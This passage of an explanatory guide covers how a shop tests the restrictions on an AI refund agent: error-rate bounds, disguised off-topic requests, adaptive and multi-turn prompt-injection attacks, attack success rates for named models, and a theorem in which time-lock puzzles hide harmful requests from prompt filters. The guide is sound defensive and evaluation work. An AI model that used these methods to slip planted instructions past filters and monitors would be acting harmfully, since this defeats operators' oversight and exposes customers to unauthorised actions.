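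To test summaries, an operator can stop recorded conversations at various points, replace the history with a summary, and let the agent continue. Comparing the results with runs that kept the full history shows how much the summary affects the agent's performance. The tests should include summaries of earlier summaries if long tasks will produce them. As in a handover to a person, order numbers, amounts and completed steps should come from the software's log instead of the summary. Running totals should also come from the log, because *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) found that inserting extra text into a long run disrupted a model's counter far more than its work on individual steps.

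## Testing whether the restriction holds

The shop now has a range statement for its refund agent, a scope classifier, limits on what the agent may read and pay, and a cap on conversation length. Testing each part separately doesn't show how well the parts work together, so the shop has to test the whole system as customers will use it.

### Four measurements

1. Acceptance inside the range. Testers send requests in the proportions of the range statement and count how many the system turns away. This comes first because a filter that rejects everything would pass all the later tests.
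2. Refusal of ordinary inputs outside the range, such as a refund request in Portuguese. Testers should include inputs just over the edge, such as a refund of €100.01 or an order from 91 days ago.
3. Refusal of disguised inputs outside the range. These need a separate count because some models in OffTopicEval refused nearly every ordinary off-topic request but accepted most of the disguised ones.
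4. Failures among accepted inputs. Testers run whole conversations with every restriction switched on, then check the agent's answers and actions. The restrictions change which inputs reach the agent, so an error rate from tests without them may not apply.

Someone should mark each test input as inside or outside the range before the system receives it. Otherwise a tester may be tempted to decide afterwards that a wrongly accepted request was inside the range.

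If n independent tests produce no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n at 95% confidence, so 3,000 clean tests support a limit of 0.1%. One error raises the limit to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n. To support a limit of 1%, the shop needs 300 tests with no errors, about 475 with one, or 630 with two.

The results below are invented. The shop chose each error-rate limit before testing, and a row passes only if the upper 95% confidence bound on its error rate is no higher than that limit.

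| What the testers count | Shop's limit | Tests | Errors | Upper limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests inside the range that the system turns away | 2% | 1,000 | 12 | 1.9% | Pass |
| Ordinary requests outside the range that it accepts | 1% | 600 | 1 | 0.8% | Pass |
| Disguised requests outside the range that it accepts | 5% | 300 | 9 | 5.2% | Fail |
| Accepted conversations with a wrong answer or action | 0.1% | 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% | Pass |
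| Forbidden refunds that the payment software carries out | None | 40 | 0 | – | Pass |

The third row fails even though the system accepted only 3% of the disguised requests, because 300 tests can't rule out a true rate slightly above 5%. The system would have passed with eight errors. If the shop keeps adding tests until the system passes, a bad system will pass too often. The shop should fix the number of tests in advance, and run a complete new set after changing the filter.

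The last row has no percentage because the payment rules are ordinary code, which always gives the same result for the same refund. Forty well-chosen cases at the edges of the rules, along with a careful reading of the code, are a better test than thousands of random cases.

### Counting kinds of attack

The 3/n rule assumes independent tests, but disguised requests are often rewordings of one another. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment that shows a large count can mislead. Researchers used two automated attack tools on the same small model, and one produced 7,132 successful attacks and the other 4,282. They then retrained a copy of the model on each collection and tried three new attacks on both copies. In the worst case, attacks succeeded in 19 of 40 tasks against the copy trained on the larger collection and in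 11 against the other copy. The larger collection also produced the weaker defence in two of the three other comparisons.

The researchers think part of the reason is that an attack tool that finds a working trick tends to reuse it with new wording. Suppose the shop's 300 disguised requests relied on only six tricks. Even if the system had refused all 300, the test could not support an upper limit below 39% on the share of tricks that work, and it would support that limit only if the testers had picked the six at random from all the tricks attackers might use. The test report should therefore give the number of distinct tricks as well as the number of requests.

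The test should also record whether the agent finishes the customer's task during an attack. In the same experiments, a filter called PromptGuard stopped most attacks by throwing out every document it flagged. The agent then completed only 16% of the tasks under one attack, because it had lost the information it needed.

### A theorem about prompt filters

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models, no fast filter can catch every harmful prompt. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are calculations that take a set number of steps to solve. Solving the one in the proof requires squaring a number t times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by the product of two large primes. Anyone who knows the primes can take a shortcut, but cryptographers believe everyone else must do the squarings one after another,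 however many computers they have.

The proof builds a model that works as follows:

1. An attacker creates a puzzle, which is quick for someone who knows the primes, and encrypts a harmful request with the solution.
2. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like a string of random bits. The attacker uses these bits to make the choices of wording that chance would otherwise make, and gets a prompt that reads like any innocent one.
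3. The model works out the bits from the wording, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out.

A filter that doesn't have time to solve the puzzle can't tell this prompt from an innocent one. The theorem depends on four conditions:

- The puzzles have to be as hard as cryptographers believe.
- The filter has to be much faster than the model. Its running time must grow more slowly than t^ε, for some ε between 0 and 1. If ε were ½ and the model took a million steps, the filter would have roughly a thousand.
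- The innocent prompts must have high entropy, meaning that they vary enough to hide the random bits.
- The model has to contain the decoder. Ball and colleagues show that every ordinary language model has a counterpart with one, but they built these counterparts for the proof and concede that their behaviour may be contrived.

A menu fails the third condition. The refund form offered 48 combinations per order, or about 5.6 bits, so ten forms in one conversation would carry about 56 bits. A product of two primes that is hard to factor needs well over a thousand bits.

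For a shop that accepts free text, the theorem mainly limits what tests can establish. The ordinary model and its counterpart give the same answers to nearly all innocent prompts, so a tester who can only send prompts would almost certainly see no difference between them. The theorem doesn't show that any model on sale contains such a decoder. Ball and colleagues argue that weaknesses in cryptography often look artificial at first, and cite a flaw in Ethereum contracts that was regarded as a theoretical edge case until thieves used it to steal more than $60 million in 2016.

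The theorem doesn't rule out a filter as slow as the model. Such a filter would roughly double the computation, and the operator would have to ask whether the filter can be trusted. Two related theorems cover slower filters, but they apply only if the model and the attacker share a secret or the attacker uses the model's public key.

Ball and colleagues also prove a similar result for filters on a model's outputs, which applies when harm is hard to recognise. A refund above €100 is easy to recognise, so the result does not apply to the check in the payment software.

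### When the attacker adapts

Real attackers see which attempts fail and change them. An attack adjusted this way to a particular defence is called an adaptive attack, and tests that use a fixed list of attacks leave it out. Narisetty and colleagues cite earlier work that tried adaptive attacks on twelve published defences, which filter text, or train or prompt the model to ignore planted instructions. The original papers reported attack success close to zero for most of these defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

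An attacker can do this without inside knowledge. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on five models with a program that rewrites its attacks after learning only whether the previous ones worked. The program gets a small number of tries and isn't told which defence it faces. On an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, a filter called PIGuard blocked all the fixed attacks but let through 28.0% of the adapted ones. Of the five defences that kept the success rate of fixed attacks close to zero on this agent, only Progent, which blocks tool calls that its rules don't permit, held against the adapted attacks.

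Ma and colleagues also found that attacks succeeded much more often when the user's request left the whole action unstated. "Refund €40 for order 1182" states the action and the details. With "refund the amount on this invoice", the agent has to take the amount from the invoice, and with "deal with this email", it has to take the whole action from the email. The shop should report results for each of these three kinds of request separately, and it could exclude the last kind from the range.

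In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues published an independent test of Progent. They ran AgentDojo on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, and averaged the results over three runs. Progent cut attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%. An adaptive attack that the researchers wrote by hand succeeded against Progent 2.6% of the time.

This evidence is encouraging but limited. The adaptive attack did worse than the fixed ones, so it can't have been very demanding, and a real attacker could have used the fixed attacks instead. The researchers tried only one attack template on one weak model, and they say a stronger attack, optimised by computer using the model's internal values, remains untested. The reduction was also smaller than Progent's developers had reported, so Progent's protection may vary with the underlying model.

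In the few tests so far, limits enforced outside the model have held better than text filters, probably because rewording an attack doesn't change the limits. Testers should also count the failures that these limits don't cover, such as false statements to customers.

Fixed lists of attacks are also becoming too easy. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models already scored near the maximum on common robustness tests, so the company trained an automated attacker to find new weaknesses.

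### Why the number of attempts matters

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. The table compares this formula with results for Claude Opus 4.5 on a test by Gray Swan, a company that tests the safety of AI models.

| Attempts | 1 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured attack success | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63.0% |
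| If attempts were independent | 4.7% | 38% | 99% |

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that some rival models reached 92% in this test. Narisetty and colleagues cite the same figures for Opus 4.5 but describe them as results for coding agents.

The measured rates rise more slowly than the formula predicts, probably because some targets are much harder than others. Suppose attempts never succeed against half of all targets, and succeed 9.4% of the time against the other half. A single attempt then succeeds 4.7% of the time on average, but at least one of ten attempts succeeds against 31% of targets, and no number of attempts succeeds against more than 50%. An operator therefore can't calculate the risk at a hundred attempts from the result at one, and has to measure it.

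Attempts can also build on one another within a conversation. Cisco compared single-message attacks with attacks spread over several messages on 15 models. The success rate against GPT-5.4 rose from 2.74% with single messages to 24.68% with several, while the rate against Amazon's Nova Lite fell by about 35 percentage points. The two rates differed by more than 15 points for eight of the models, so single-message tests are a poor substitute for tests with whole conversations.

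### Current models

Newer models resist fixed attacks much better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, gives results on a Gray Swan benchmark of 1,804 attacks taken from public competitions.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

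The best result from another company was 9.2% at 15 attempts, for Gemini 3.7 Flash. In December 2026, Gray Swan launched its own public comparison of models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% against Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Anthropic's models were close behind Gemini. The choice of model therefore matters a great deal, especially for an operator who wants to host an open one.

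Anthropic also reports results against attackers that had adapted. For the coding tests, Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on the test scenarios using earlier Claude models, then ran it on Fable 5.1. Probes, an extra safeguard, inspect what the agent's tools return.

| Test of Fable 5.1, with 200 attempts per scenario | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
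| Coding, earlier attacker | 9.26% | 31 of 40 |
| The same, with probes | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| The same, with probes | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Controlling a computer screen | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| The same, with probes | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |

Against the stronger attacker, the probes stopped more than three-quarters of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, but they protected only two more scenarios, so they made little difference to an attacker allowed 200 attempts. Anthropic regards this test as highly permissive, since real attackers rarely get to practise on the exact target. The test still shows that the attack success rate for one model can be 0.1% or 57%, depending on the attacker.

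Small samples also make these results uncertain. A result of two scenarios out of 14 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 39%. In a browser test with ten attempts in each of 110 scenarios, no attack succeeded when Anthropic's strongest safeguards were on. Attempts within a scenario are probably related, so it is safer to treat the sample size as 110 than as 1,100, which gives an upper limit of about 2.7% on the true success rate. The attacks in that test were developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so this limit doesn't apply to attacks written for Fable 5.1.

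Results for one kind of task don't carry over to another. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it controlled a computer screen, 17.8% of attacks succeeded at the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th.

Most of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 in the coding tests succeeded against an older model. When Fable's safety classifiers block a request that looks like risky cybersecurity work, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. In the test with the stronger attacker, Opus 4.8 handled about 64% of requests, and every successful attack was against it. None succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Fable might have done worse on the requests it never received, since those looked the most dangerous. An operator therefore has to test the fallback as well as the main model.

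### Limiting attempts

Since the risk grows with each attempt, the shop might limit attempts by locking an account for a day after five rejected messages. If each attempt has an independent 0.1% chance of success, five attempts give an attacker about a 0.5% chance. But someone with a hundred accounts gets 500 attempts and a 39% chance. The limit works best when accounts are hard to create, which is one reason to require customers to log in and have a recent order.

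The lock will also lock out some honest customers. With a 2% false rejection rate, almost nobody would have five messages rejected by chance, but one person's messages tend to be alike, so if one is rejected, the others are likely to be rejected too. A customer who writes in Portuguese would probably be locked out after the fifth message. The system should tell such customers why it can't help and pass them to staff before the lock applies.

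Limits on accounts do little against instructions planted in a document. In Anthropic's example, one malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes can affect every agent that summarises it. The shop should therefore also count rejections by source and stop reading content from a web page or sender after a few rejections. An attacker can also practise on a copy of the same model elsewhere, then use only the attack that worked. Gray Swan's coding attacker learned on earlier Claude models and still succeeded, so the shop should not treat few attempts on its own site as proof of low risk.

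### Keeping the evidence current

The test results apply only while the accepted inputs resemble the test set. The failure rate can rise by the same factor as the kind of input whose share grows most, so the shop should count its accepted conversations by task, language and the other groups in the range statement.

Suppose 20% of the tests were in German and the shop accepts 1,000 conversations a week. The shop should expect about 200 in German, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.2 × 0.8) ≈ 13. An alarm set three standard deviations above the expected count would go off at about 240. If the shop watches 20 groups this way, it makes 1,040 checks a year and can expect one or two false alarms. If German rose to 40% of use, the upper limit on the failure rate would double, from 0.1% to 0.2%, and the shop could bring it back to 0.1% by running more German tests.

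Counting groups won't reveal a change within a group, such as a new date format on the carrier's page, so staff should also read a random sample of accepted conversations. If they read 300 a month and find no errors, the monthly failure rate is probably below 1%. That is enough to catch a serious decline, but confirming a rate below 0.1% would take 3,000 conversations a month. Staff should also read some rejected messages to see which honest customers the restriction wrongly turns away.

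The shop should repeat its tests after any change to the model, the system prompt, a tool or a setting. Even one setting can have a large effect. Cisco found that turning on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast reduced the success rate of attacks over several messages by 44.83 percentage points. Settings can also change without the shop changing them. Gray Swan found that some of its earlier "without thinking" tests had run with thinking on because the default for newer Claude models had changed. Testers should set each value explicitly instead of relying on defaults, and record it.

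A new release can also change which model answers. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests in early use than Fable 5.1 did. Fewer requests therefore go to the older models. This change may well make the system more resistant to planted instructions, given the results for Fable 5.1, but an operator who upgrades would have to run new tests to find out.

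Saved inputs make a test easy to repeat, but the results become less reliable if staff adjust the system prompt after each failure and rerun the same inputs. The score will then rise partly because the prompt now fits those inputs. The shop should set aside some inputs that staff never use to adjust the prompt, and add new attacks as researchers publish them.

Widening the range follows the same order as the first tests. To add Portuguese, the shop could have the agent draft replies that staff check before sending. If 300 drafts contain no errors, the upper limit on the error rate in Portuguese is 1%. If Portuguese will make up 5% of use, the limit for all conversations is then 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 1% ≈ 0.15%. To stay at 0.1%, the shop has to run more tests before it lets the agent answer in Portuguese on its own.
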